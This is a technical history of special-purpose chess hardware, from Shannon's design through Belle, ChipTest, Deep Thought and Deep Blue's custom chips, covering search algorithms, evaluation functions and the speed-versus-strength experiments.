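# Special-purpose game-playing hardware and its displacement by commodity processors

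## How a game-playing program works and which parts a chip can speed up

Special-purpose game-playing hardware has circuits designed to play one game, most often chess. Engineers built these machines from the late 1970s to the mid-2000s, and four of them (Belle, Deep Thought, Deep Blue and Hydra) were among the strongest chess machines of their time. Better programs on mass-produced processors later overtook them all. Go developed somewhat differently. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, ran on Google's TPUs, chips that speed up neural networks of any kind, and strong Go programs now run on consumer graphics cards. This history also matters for policy, because some governments try to control advanced AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on, and the game machines are a well-measured case of better software gradually reducing a hardware advantage.

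### The three parts of a chess program

Twentieth-century chess programs share a design that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. His paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) split the task into small routines. One makes a move on a board held in memory, six each list the moves for one type of piece, one collects all the legal moves, one scores a position, and a master routine picks the move. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips in IBM's Deep Blue, groups this work into three components. The move generator produces the possible moves. The evaluation function scores how good a position is. The search control directs the look-ahead and carries the scores of future positions back to the current one.

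Move generation is simple but laborious. Shannon's routine for a bishop steps along a diagonal one square at a time. It lists each empty square as a possible move and stops at the first piece it meets, listing a capture if that piece is an enemy. It then does the same for the next diagonal.

For the evaluation function Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. In shortened notation it reads

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

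Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns) and m for legal moves. The king's weight of 200 outweighs everything else, so checkmate decides the score. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, two more isolated pawns than Black, and ten more legal moves, the formula gives 2 − 1 + 1 = +2, an advantage worth two pawns.

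### Minimax

Such a formula is crude, and a program makes up for that by applying it to positions several moves ahead. Shannon's smallest example gives White three possible moves and Black three replies to each, making nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move and expect +1. This procedure, called minimax, works backwards from the end of each line, taking the minimum score where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves.

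A ply is one move by one player, so Shannon's example is a search of 2 plies. The number of lines to search grows very fast with depth. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and estimated that there are 10^120 possible games. A machine that examined one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs therefore stop at a chosen depth and evaluate the positions there, but even that takes a lot of computation. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average at about 35 moves per position. With that average, a search of eight plies, or four moves by each side, has 35^8 lines, or about 2.25 trillion. At a million positions per second, it would take 26 days.

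### Alpha-beta search

Most of those lines cannot affect the choice of move. In Shannon's example, White's first move guarantees +1. Suppose the first reply the program examines to the second move scores −7. Black can then hold White to −7 or worse, so the second move is inferior whatever the other two replies score, and the program can skip them. If the same happens with the third move, the program examines five positions instead of the nine that minimax needs, and reaches the same answer. Alpha-beta search applies this rule throughout the tree, keeping two running bounds, alpha and beta, on the scores that the two sides can already secure.

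How much it saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program always tries the best move first, a tree with W moves per position and a depth of D plies needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Knuth and Moore. With 35 moves and 8 plies the formula gives 35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249, about 750,000 times fewer than full minimax. The search of 26 days shrinks to three seconds. With the worst move always first, Hsu notes, alpha-beta saves nothing at all.

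Programmers have therefore worked hard to make programs try good moves early. The programs try captures first, starting with the most valuable victim, and then moves that refuted similar lines elsewhere in the tree. They also search to 1 ply, then 2, then 3, and use the best moves from each round to order the next. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well this ordering worked in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. In the parts of the tree searched most deeply, the first move tried caused more than 90 to 95 percent of cutoffs. The share was lower near the final positions, where programs do most of their work. In earlier reports that they collected, chess programs searched trees 1.2 to 2.2 times the size of the minimal tree. Some of these figures make the programs look better than they are, since searches to an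 odd number of plies appear more efficient than searches to an even number.

With good move ordering, each further ply multiplies the work by roughly the square root of 35, or about six, so a machine six times faster can search one ply deeper in the same time, and a machine a thousand times faster can search not quite four plies deeper.

### Quiescence search and the transposition table

Stopping at a fixed depth can produce a misleading score, as Shannon recognized. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a queen, the formula puts the capturing side nine points ahead, although the other side will recapture at once. Quiescence search follows captures, and in some programs checks, beyond the depth limit until the position is quiet. At each step, the side to move may decline to capture and accept the current score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search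 matched one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by up to a thousand. Because quiescence search takes up at least half of a typical program's computing time, a chess circuit has to generate captures quickly.

This only partly solves the problem. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can push four pawns, one after another, into the path of the attacking bishop. An 8-ply search ends with four pawns gone and the queen apparently safe, because the pawn moves have delayed her loss past the search limit. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

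A plain tree search also wastes work by examining the same position more than once, since moves A, B and C often lead to the same position as C, B and A. A transposition table avoids this by storing positions already searched, each with its score, the depth of the search that produced the score, and the best move found. Most programs find entries quickly with a method that Albert Zobrist published in 1970. It assigns a random number to each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares and combines the numbers for the pieces on the board with the exclusive-or operation. The result serves as the position's address in the table. An ordinary move changes only two of the numbers, so updating the address takes almost no computation. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising repeated positions shrank the minimal tree for a 9-ply chess search about fourfold. The table needs a large memory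 but very little logic, so it is less suited to custom circuits than move generation is.

### Measuring strength

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. For a player rated D points above the opponent the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 91.

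Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual landmarks on the chess rating scale: 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster, and 2882 for the highest rating Magnus Carlsen had reached. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who play each other. Games between computers cannot place them on the human scale, and Regan counts no more than a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions in 40 years. Human-scale ratings for the older machines are therefore rough.

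### What circuits can speed up

In his 1950 paper, Shannon imagined special hardware for chess, a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, but he set the idea aside because of the cost. The attraction was speed. Half a century later, Hsu wrote that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the work that one Deep Blue chip did for a single position.

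Move generation is the most obvious part to speed up with a chip. Shannon's bishop routine visits squares one at a time, but a circuit can give each of the 64 squares its own small block of logic and send signals across the board from all the pieces at once. Such a circuit works out every move even when the search needs only one. This would be a bad algorithm in software, but Hsu points out that it takes no extra time in hardware.

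Evaluation also suits circuits, because many of its terms are independent and separate blocks can compute them at the same time. But software can often dismiss a position on a quick estimate if it is out of balance by more than a pawn, as 60 to 90 percent of positions typically are in a 12-ply search of all moves. Search control is harder to divide among many circuits, because alpha-beta saves work by using the result of one line to skip parts of the next. Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit from extra processor cores.

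Speeding up one part of a program has a limited effect on its overall speed. By Amdahl's law, if a part takes a fraction p of the running time and a circuit makes it s times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. A fivefold gain on 60 percent of the work makes the whole program only 1.9 times faster. Boulé and Zilic, at McGill University in Montreal, encountered this limit when they moved the move generator of a program called MBChess onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, move generation alone became almost five times faster, but the gain fell to about two times when the full move-ordering heuristics were running. On an internet chess server, the program had a rating of 1844 with the chip and 1692 without it, a difference that corresponds to an expected score of 71 percent for the version with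 the chip.

The same chip would have been useless to a better program such as Crafty, which could already make and take back 30 million moves per second in software on the same PC. The chip could do at most 10 million, and its link to the PC could not carry even that many. Boulé concluded that an FPGA could help Crafty only if it also took over the search and the evaluation.

### From the CPU to the game-specific chip

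Processors differ in how much of the task their designers fix in the circuits. A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, and it is better suited to chess than it looks. A chessboard has 64 squares and a modern CPU handles 64-bit numbers, so a program can store the positions of all the white rooks in one number. Regan shows how a program can then update a rook's range along a row in two machine cycles. Such techniques reduced the advantage of special hardware.

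A graphics processing unit (GPU) is less versatile than a CPU but can do the same operation on many numbers at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs for images, but neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. AI accelerators are more specialised still. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* defines them as processors specialised for the massive parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, and includes both Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. They get some of their speed from lower numerical precision, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the throughput. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that these chips are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs on AI work, but perform poorly on other calculations. They are still programmable, so the same accelerator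 can run a Go network and later a translation system.

An FPGA is hard to place in this order because it can become almost any digital circuit, including a chess machine, and its owner can correct or replace the design later. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) measured the effect of this flexibility by comparing the same set of circuits built as FPGA designs and as fixed chips of the same generation. For plain logic, the FPGA took about 35 times the silicon area, was three to four times slower, and used about 14 times the dynamic power (the power used in switching). Ready-made memory and multiplier blocks reduced the difference in area to as little as 18 times.

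A game-specific chip avoids that overhead by building the rules or knowledge of one game permanently into its circuits. It is the fastest option for a given manufacturing process, but also the hardest to change. Designers can leave some numbers adjustable, as Hsu did with the weights of the evaluation function, but a new search method may require a new chip, and the old one has no other use.

### Training compute and running compute

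In Shannon's design, nearly all the computing happens during the game. The piece values in the formula were chess players' common rules of thumb, and the weights for weak pawns and legal moves were Shannon's own rough estimates. Shannon considered a higher-level program that would adjust these numbers based on game results, but found the methods known at the time impractical.

Programs built on neural networks do something close to this on a large scale. Training compute is the calculation needed to create the network by adjusting its numbers over a large body of examples or games. Running compute is the calculation needed to use the network afterwards, which CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* calls inference. In a game, the running compute for one move is roughly the compute needed to evaluate one position multiplied by the number of positions the search examines. The developer trains the network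 once, but users have to run it at every move. A finished network is a file of numbers, so a computer far weaker than the one that trained it can often run it, at fewer positions per second.

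## Belle to Deep Thought: chess built into circuits, 1977–1994

In 1966 Richard Greenblatt at MIT wrote a chess program that played like a weak tournament amateur, better than any earlier program. Ten years later the leading program, Northwestern University's Chess 4.5, played like a strong amateur, and part of the improvement came from faster hardware. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that Chess 4.5 was more than 200 rating points stronger on a Cyber 176 supercomputer than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower.

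*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes two camps among the chess programmers of the time. The emulation camp wanted computers to choose moves as people do, while the engineering camp accepted whatever worked. The engineering camp took the lead in the 1970s, when results showed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. Since an extra ply takes roughly six times the computation, programmers competed for time on the fastest computers. The alternative was to build a computer that only searched chess positions.

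CHEOPS, the Chess-Oriented Processing System, was an early machine of this kind. John Moussouris, Jack Holloway and Greenblatt developed it at MIT at the end of the 1970s, and its chess processor could examine more than 100,000 positions per second. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the design to Edward Fredkin, who had conceived an eight-by-eight hardware array, like a chessboard. The machine was used by Tech 2 and by a brute-force version of Greenblatt's Mac Hack, which searched every move to a given depth. Fredkin also offered a series of prizes for chess computers. Belle and Deep Thought, which won the first two, both had an eight-by-eight array.

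### Belle's three versions

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, began writing a chess program for a PDP-11 minicomputer at Bell Laboratories in 1972. In software, it examined about 200 positions per second. Its early tournaments persuaded Thompson that brute force was the right approach, and his colleague Joe Condon designed circuits to make the program faster.

Condon's first move generator, from 1976, worked much as a program would. One register stepped through the board until it found a friendly piece. A counter supplied possible displacements for that piece, such as two columns across and none up for a rook, and a test circuit checked whether the resulting move fitted the position. Moves that passed this test went to the software, which did everything else.

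The second version of Belle, in 1978, did more of the work in hardware. It had a hardware evaluator and transposition table, and the move generator kept its own stack of moves, so the PDP-11 only had to run the alpha-beta search and control the three devices. Belle examined 5,000 positions per second. It won all four of its games at that year's North American computer championship, including one against Chess 4.7, which examined about 3,500 per second.

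For the third version, in 1980, Condon and Thompson replaced the square-by-square generator with 64 transmitter-receiver pairs, one for each square. They also moved the alpha-beta search into microcode, the low-level instructions that drive the circuits directly. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* puts the machine's speed at 160,000 positions per second, 32 times that of the 1978 machine and 800 times that of the original software. Each additional ply multiplies the work by about six, so an 800-fold speedup allows nearly four more plies. Belle could now search about eight plies in the middle of a game, and it won the 1980 world computer championship in Linz.

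### How the move generator found a move

Condon and Thompson write in *Belle Chess Hardware* (1988, first published in 1982) that the advantage of Belle's special-purpose hardware was speed. Much of that speed came from the 1980 move generator, whose design lasted for nearly two decades, as Hsu used the same basic algorithm in the chips for Deep Thought and Deep Blue. For each square, the generator has a register that records the piece there, a transmitter that sends out attack signals, and a receiver that detects signals from other squares. The signal of a rook, bishop or queen passes through empty squares and stops at the first piece it meets.

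Suppose that White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a bishop on f1 and a pawn on e4, while Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5 and a bishop on a6. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) It is White's move. The pawn and the rook can each take the queen, and White's bishop can take Black's bishop. The generator works as follows:

1. **Find the most valuable victim.** All of White's pieces send out attack signals at once. The receivers on d5 and a6 each detect an attack on a black piece and raise a priority signal, which is higher for a queen than for a bishop. A network of circuits compares the signals from all 64 squares and selects d5.
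2. **Find the least valuable attacker.** The circuit on d5 now sends signals outward in every direction from which a piece could capture on that square. The receivers on e4 and d1 detect signals that match the pieces standing there. This time the cheaper piece has priority, so the generator's first move is pawn takes queen.
3. **Mask what has been searched.** The machine plays that move and searches the positions that follow. When it returns for another move, it switches off e4 as an attacker of the queen, and the first two steps now produce rook takes queen. With no attackers of the queen left, it switches off d5 as a victim. The next move is bishop takes bishop.

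Empty squares have the lowest priority as victims, so quiet moves come after all the captures. This order suits alpha-beta, since taking a queen with a pawn is nearly always good. In a forum post, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the rival program Cray Blitz, credited Belle with the first use of this capture order (Hyatt, 2002). The same circuits catch illegal moves. If the side to move can capture the enemy king, the opponent's last move was illegal, and the search goes back a step.

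In the example, the first step works out White's attacks on every square and then discards all but the attack on the queen. A program would have spent instructions on each discarded attack, but in Belle they took no extra time. The delay depends on how long a signal takes to cross the board and pass through the comparison network, not on the number of moves. The design needs 64 copies of the circuit and a great deal of wiring.

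The masks also need memory, because a deep search leaves an unfinished list of moves at every ply and the machine has to record how far it got in each. Belle kept this record in what its designers called a disable-stack, which stored mask bits for each square and was 64 levels deep. Hsu describes two bits per level, one for attackers and one for victims. A participant in the same forum discussion pointed out that Condon and Thompson's description has only one.

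Tiny Tapeout's *Chess*, a recent hobby project, recreates Belle's move generator on a small section of a shared chip. It needs only 256 bits of memory for the board and 64 for the mask, but the chip lacks the space to compute all 64 squares in a single cycle, as Belle did.

### Thompson's self-play experiments

Thompson also used Belle to measure how much the deeper search allowed by greater speed improved play. He matched copies of the machine that differed only in search depth, so any difference in results had to come from the depth. In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against one that searched a ply deeper, over a range from three to eight plies. The three-ply version, BELLE(3), scored 4 points out of 20 against BELLE(4), and BELLE(4) scored 5.5 out of 20 against BELLE(5).

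Turning the Elo formula around converts such scores into rating differences. If the stronger side scores a fraction E of the points, its lead is

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

BELLE(4) scored 16 out of 20, so E is 0.8 and the lead is 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 240 points. BELLE(5) scored 14.5 out of 20, a lead of about 170 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), which reviews all the published experiments of this type, reports an average gain of 246 points per ply over the whole experiment.

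This average agreed with a separate rule of thumb from Monty Newborn, who had compared the speeds of various programs with their tournament results and suggested that doubling a program's speed gained it about 100 points. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, one more ply requires log₂(5.5), or 2.46, doublings, which gives 246 points, or roughly 250. The agreement depends on the branching factor and the rounding. In 1995, Hsu and colleagues summarised the same findings as 200 points per ply, with each ply needing six times the speed, which works out at only 77 points per doubling.

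In the second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all. Each additional ply added an average of 217 rating points. Ratings rose almost in a straight line at first, but more slowly above about 2000 points. Belle was already above that level, which was discouraging for anyone planning a faster machine. Thompson nevertheless estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies might compete for the world title.

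Twenty games per match are too few to show how firm the flattening was. Hsu and colleagues describe a serious falling-off beyond eight plies, whereas Heinz sees only a slight hint of one, starting at six. By Heinz's method, the standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), which is 0.10 for BELLE(5)'s score of 0.725. The 95 percent range for the true score therefore runs from about 0.53 to 0.92, which corresponds to a rating lead of 20 to 425 points. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier chess experiments had enough games to measure the differences reliably, and that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

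Heinz then ran an experiment of that size, with 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 searching 5 to 12 plies. This time the results showed diminishing returns, with 95 percent confidence. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, but lost about as often. Thompson was probably right that returns diminish, though Belle's games could not prove it.

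### A $17,000 machine and a $10 million computer

At the 1982 North American championship, Belle beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer. The Computer History Museum puts the cost of Belle at $17,000 and that of the Cray at $10 million. A single game is weak evidence about which was the better player, but Belle also searched faster. Even in 1986, Cray Blitz searched only about 100,000 positions per second, fewer than Belle had managed in 1980. Most of the Cray's price paid for abilities that chess did not use.

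In the same year, the US Customs Service impounded Belle under the Export Control Act as Thompson was taking it to the Soviet Union for an exhibition. Thompson said that the machine's parts were ordinary commercial components and that its only military use would be to drop it out of an airplane.

Belle was the first computer to earn the US national master title, and its builders won the first Fredkin prize, worth $5,000, for this. Hsu and colleagues date the title to 1982 in one article and 1983 in another. The US Chess Federation rated the machine at 2250. Belle entered the next world computer championship as the favourite but finished sixth.

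### HiTech's 64 chips and Hsu's single chip

The next important chess machine, HiTech, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Carl Ebeling designed it in a group led by Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion. It generated moves on 64 custom chips, one for each square, and searched about 120,000 positions per second, slightly fewer than Belle. HiTech won the North American championship in 1985. At the world championship the following year, it lost in the last round to Cray Blitz, which took the title on a tiebreak.

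Berliner asked a graduate student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, to help redesign HiTech's evaluation hardware. In *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, a review of Hsu's memoir, Case (2003) recounts that after about a week Hsu doubted that the job needed 64 chips. Hsu had a copy of the Belle paper at home and began to consider how to fit Belle's move generator onto one chip, since the existing design was too large.

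The disable-stack was one reason the move generator was so large, and Hsu found a way to eliminate it. The generator always produces moves in the same order, from the most valuable victim to the least and, for each victim, from the least valuable attacker to the most. The last move searched is therefore enough to show which moves have already been tried. If the last move was rook takes queen, for example, the machine must already have tried pawn takes queen. Software would store the mask of tried moves, because recomputing it takes longer than looking it up. On a chip, recomputing it is better, because a slightly modified version of the decoding circuits, which are needed anyway, can do so just as fast as a lookup and in less space. Hsu also cut the number of long wires from 384 to 48, using an arrangement from a magazine article about a shared data bus.

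The finished chip had 35,925 transistors. Hsu and colleagues report that the design, simulation and layout took six months, and that the first working copies arrived four months later. Hsu had to do almost all the layout by hand. A US Defense Department research programme paid for fabrication, which used a rather coarse process whose smallest features measured three microns. The chip could still process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as HiTech's 64 chips. According to Hyatt, Thompson advised Hsu during the work.

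Case remarks that much depended on timing. No process available five years earlier could have made the chip, and five years later the original Belle design would have fitted on a single chip without Hsu's improvements, and someone else would probably have built it.

### ChipTest and singular extensions

Thomas Anantharaman, another graduate student, had written a simple chess program, and the two students connected it to the new move-generator chip. The program and chip together searched 30,000 to 50,000 positions per second, depending on the account. The chip could generate moves far faster than that, but the workstation, which did the rest of the search, limited the speed.

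Hsu built a search engine around the chip so that the workstation would not have to take part at every position. He had only seven weeks before the 1986 North American championship, so he left out two rules of chess, castling and the draw by repetition. Software on the host computer searched the first few plies with the full rules, and the hardware searched the later plies, where most of the positions are, without those two. Later machines, including Deep Blue, also combined a flexible software search near the root with a fast hardware search further down.

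The new machine, ChipTest, contained parts worth no more than $1,000. It still had bugs when the tournament began, and it won two games, lost two and drew one. A year later it searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second and won every game at the same event, including one against Cray Blitz, the reigning world champion.

Part of the improvement between the two tournaments was in software. At the 1986 event Hsu had watched two other programs follow a line in which every move was forced and neither could calculate the outcome, so whichever came out ahead did so by luck. Hsu's solution was the singular extension, which searches deeper wherever one reply is better than all the alternatives by more than a set margin. If a bishop is trapped, for instance, the defender may delay its loss for several moves, but usually has fewer good replies at each turn. Eventually only one remains, and the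 search follows it until the bishop is captured. This adds depth where a fixed limit is most likely to mislead the program, without deepening the whole search. In one game the method let the machine announce a forced mate in 19 moves (37 plies), far beyond the reach of any brute-force search.

### Deep Thought

Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, provided about $5,000 for the students' next machine, Deep Thought. It had two processors and about 250 chips on a single circuit board, controlled by a workstation. Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, who had joined for ChipTest, worked on Deep Thought's evaluation function. The processors were hardly faster than ChipTest's, but better control of the search made them about 30 percent more efficient. The 2001 paper *Deep Blue*, by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, gives Deep Thought's speed as about 700,000 positions per second, while the 1990 article gives 750,000.

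The evaluation hardware scored the placement of pieces, the pawn structure, passed pawns (those with no enemy pawn able to stop them) and the arrangement of rooks and pawns on each column. Software set the roughly 120 weights, and the team largely automated the choice of values. It collected 900 games between masters and looked for weights that would make the machine choose the moves the masters had played. One method changed a single weight at a time and repeated the searches, which would have taken years for the whole set. Nowatzyk devised a method that took a few days, treating the evaluation as a linear equation and fitting all the weights together by least squares. The resulting evaluation function was about as good as the hand-tuned ones in HiTech and Cray Blitz, but the best commercial chess machines still had better ones, developed over many years.

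In late 1988 Deep Thought tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles at a major tournament in Long Beach, California, where it also beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Campbell and colleagues call the win over Larsen the first by a machine against a grandmaster in tournament play, although HiTech also beat a grandmaster in 1988 and has a rival claim. Deep Thought's rating over 25 consecutive games exceeded 2650 on the US scale, which won its team the second Fredkin prize, for grandmaster-level performance. By the summer of 1990 its official US rating was 2552, at the lower end of the grandmaster range.

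These results were better than Thompson's experiments had suggested. Deep Thought was a little over four times as fast as Belle, which is about 2.1 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, with no flattening, a machine that fast should have been rated around 2460. Deep Thought's official rating was 90 points higher than that, and its rating on the prize-winning run was nearly 200 points higher. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues took such results to mean that the flattening had not happened. They suggested that Belle was not designed to exploit greater speed, that the newer machines searched more selectively, and that deep searches might need different chess knowledge. If any of these explanations is right, the comparison does not test speed alone, because Deep Thought also had a better search. Its success is compatible with the diminishing returns that Heinz later found in a program whose search stayed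 the same.

In October 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought in both games of an exhibition match, although it could search more than two million positions per second. The team, part of which had moved to IBM that year, estimated how much more speed it would need. Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger, and might gain another 200 by studying the machine's games. At 200 points per ply, closing a gap of 550 points would take about three more plies. Each ply required six times the speed, so three required 216 times the base speed of 700,000 positions per second, or about 150 million. The estimate assumed that each extra ply would add as much strength as the one before.

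### Deep Thought 2

IBM's first step toward that speed was Deep Thought 2, which the team completed in 1991. It used the same move-generator chip as Deep Thought but had up to 24 chess processors instead of the usual two. Some processors failed over the years, and the team did not replace them. With 14 running, the machine searched three to five million positions per second. Each processor could search 500,000 per second on its own, so the 14 together reached about 40 to 70 percent of their theoretical combined speed.

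The team also rewrote the search software. Deep Thought 2 won the North American championships of 1991 and 1994 and beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. In 1995 it lost to Fritz, a program running on an ordinary PC. Its international rating was close to 2600, about 200 points below Kasparov's.

The evaluation hardware had more memory than Deep Thought's and recognised a few more features, but it was still simple. For example, it could not recognise endings with bishops of opposite colour, in which each side has one bishop and the two stand on squares of different colours, so neither can attack the other or contest the same squares. Such endings are often drawn even when one side has an extra pawn or two. A machine without this knowledge may trade into one that it scores as winning and then be unable to win.

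Deep Thought 2's evaluation was built into its circuits, so the team had to add missing chess knowledge with a software patch, which it called a "band-aid". In a program that ran entirely in software, a few more lines of code would have been enough. Campbell and colleagues report that the patch slowed the system and caused numerous search errors at the interface between hardware and software. The team kept it because the machine played better with the added knowledge, even at the lower speed.

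## Deep Blue's chess chips, 1995–1997

After the trouble with Deep Thought 2's software patch, the IBM team wanted the chips in its next machine to hold as much chess knowledge as possible from the start. Hsu spent three years designing the new chip, compared with six months for Deep Thought's chip, which only generated moves. The new chip was a complete chess machine, with an evaluation function, a search controller and a move generator that still used Belle's basic algorithm.

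In 1995 Hsu and colleagues planned to mount 1,024 of these chips, with a hardware transposition table, in a rack about the size of an office refrigerator. They expected an effective speed of about a billion positions per second. The team later dropped the rack and plugged the chips into an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial supercomputer that links many workstation processors through a fast network. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell says it was a relief not to have to design the entire machine.

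### The 1996 match

The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults. Corrected ones came in January 1996, three weeks before the match against Kasparov in Philadelphia, which left little time for testing. Programming errors crashed the system during the match, and the team had to restart it a couple of times. The team also gave no weight to some patterns the chips could recognise, because it did not yet know how to use them.

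Deep Blue nevertheless won the first game, the first win by a computer against a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. After four games the score was 2–2. Kasparov offered a draw early in the fifth game, but the Deep Blue team declined. The team explains in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that it did so because neither side had a clear advantage. Kasparov won that game and the next to take the match 4–2.

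Hsu concluded that speed was not enough, because a human opponent learns during a match. Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses within four games. In an earlier example from 1984, the international master David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0. The two were of similar strength, but Levy knew the typical weaknesses of computers and steered the games towards them.

Hsu wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that "chip speed is secondary." The aim was to put every evaluation term from the chess books on one chip, and to add terms for the known weaknesses of computers. Between the two matches, the team spent most of its time on the evaluation function and barely changed the software that divided up the search.

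### The 1997 machine

The team built a second version of the chip and more than doubled the number of chips. Campbell and colleagues give these figures for the two machines:

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM processors | 36 | 30 |
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, one chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
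| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | about 8,000 |

Each of the 30 processors controlled 16 chips, on two cards of eight. Each chip had 1.5 million transistors on a square 1.4 centimetres wide and used about one watt, so all 480 together drew about 480 watts. Hsu used a 0.6-micron manufacturing process, which was no longer state of the art.

The chip's clock was also slow. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2* lists it at 24 MHz, when a good PC ran at 180 MHz or more. But the chip needed only about ten clock cycles per position, so it could process about 2.4 million positions per second.

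### One search, level by level

Hsu describes a 12-ply search in three stages. One of the 30 processors acts as the master and searches the first four plies in software, which produces roughly a thousand positions. The master distributes these among all 30 processors, including itself, and they search four more plies in software. They pass the resulting positions, about a million, to the chess chips, which search the last four plies and then the captures and checks of the quiescence search.

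The software handled less than one percent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth, so the team could make the software search as complicated as it liked with almost no loss of speed. While a chip was searching, its host processor could start searches on other chips. If a chip had not finished after 8,000 positions, or three to four milliseconds, the host stopped it and searched that line further in software, so that several chips could share the work.

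The chips used a simplified form of alpha-beta that compared each line with a single test value instead of keeping two bounds, and returned only whether the position was better or worse than that value. This saved memory on the chip and was usually enough, since for most moves the search only has to show that they are worse than the best move so far. When the host needed an exact score, it repeated the search with different test values, sometimes on several chips at once.

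Deep Blue's software searched forcing lines far beyond 12 plies, using a refined form of Deep Thought's singular extensions. It gave a side credit, measured in quarters of a ply, for a move much better than the alternatives, and less credit for a move that was one of two or three good ones. Once a side had more than two plies of credit, the program searched that line more deeply, adding one ply for a credit of 2.5 and two for a credit of 3.25. It then subtracted the same amount from both sides' credit. The program kept a separate total for each side because, with a shared one, a line in which both sides had forced moves could have been extended almost without end.

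Campbell and colleagues ran a smaller version of the machine on two positions from the 1997 match and estimated that a nominal 12-ply search reached between 29 and 40 plies on its longest lines. Extending these lines typically reduced the search depth everywhere else by two plies, but the full machine still searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes. The team had preferred selective search since Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine.

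### Fast and slow evaluation

The chip scored positions in two steps. The first, the fast evaluation, took one clock cycle and added up the terms that were large and easy to compute. The most important was the value of each piece, adjusted for the square it stood on. Another term detected a passed pawn that the enemy king could no longer catch. If the fast score was well above or below the test value, the chip skipped the second step.

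Otherwise the chip started the slow evaluation, which scored subtler features such as king safety, pins and pawn structure. The slow evaluation scanned the board one column at a time, using the same circuits for each column. It took 11 cycles, one for each of the eight columns plus three more. Circuits for scoring the whole board at once would have been too big for the chip, and even the column-by-column version filled nearly half of the chip's core.

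In a search of realistic depth, only about 15 percent of positions needed the 11-cycle slow evaluation, so it added an average of 1.65 cycles per position. The chip kept this share low by estimating each position's slow score from a running average of recent results. Positions examined one after another usually differ by only a move or two, so their slow scores are similar. Without this estimate, the chip would have needed a wider safety margin and would have computed the slow evaluation more often.

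### Eight thousand features

The chip could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, and software could set the weight of each. It had 8,150 adjustable numbers in total, 8,096 of them in tables. Some were used only for control or covered impossible cases, such as a pawn on its own side's first row.

The table for rooks shows what the team could and could not change. For each column of the board, the chip established five facts:

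- whether there was an enemy pawn on the column (2 possibilities)
- how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (4)
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2)
- how many rooks were free of their own pawns (3)
- how close the column was to the centre (4)

Together, these five facts have 192 possible combinations for each side. The team could give each combination a different value and change the values between games, but adding a sixth fact would have required a new chip.

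Before each search, a program on the master processor chose values that suited the current position and loaded them into the chips. The team wanted to repeat this deeper in the search, such as after an exchange of queens, but calculating and loading a full set took too long.

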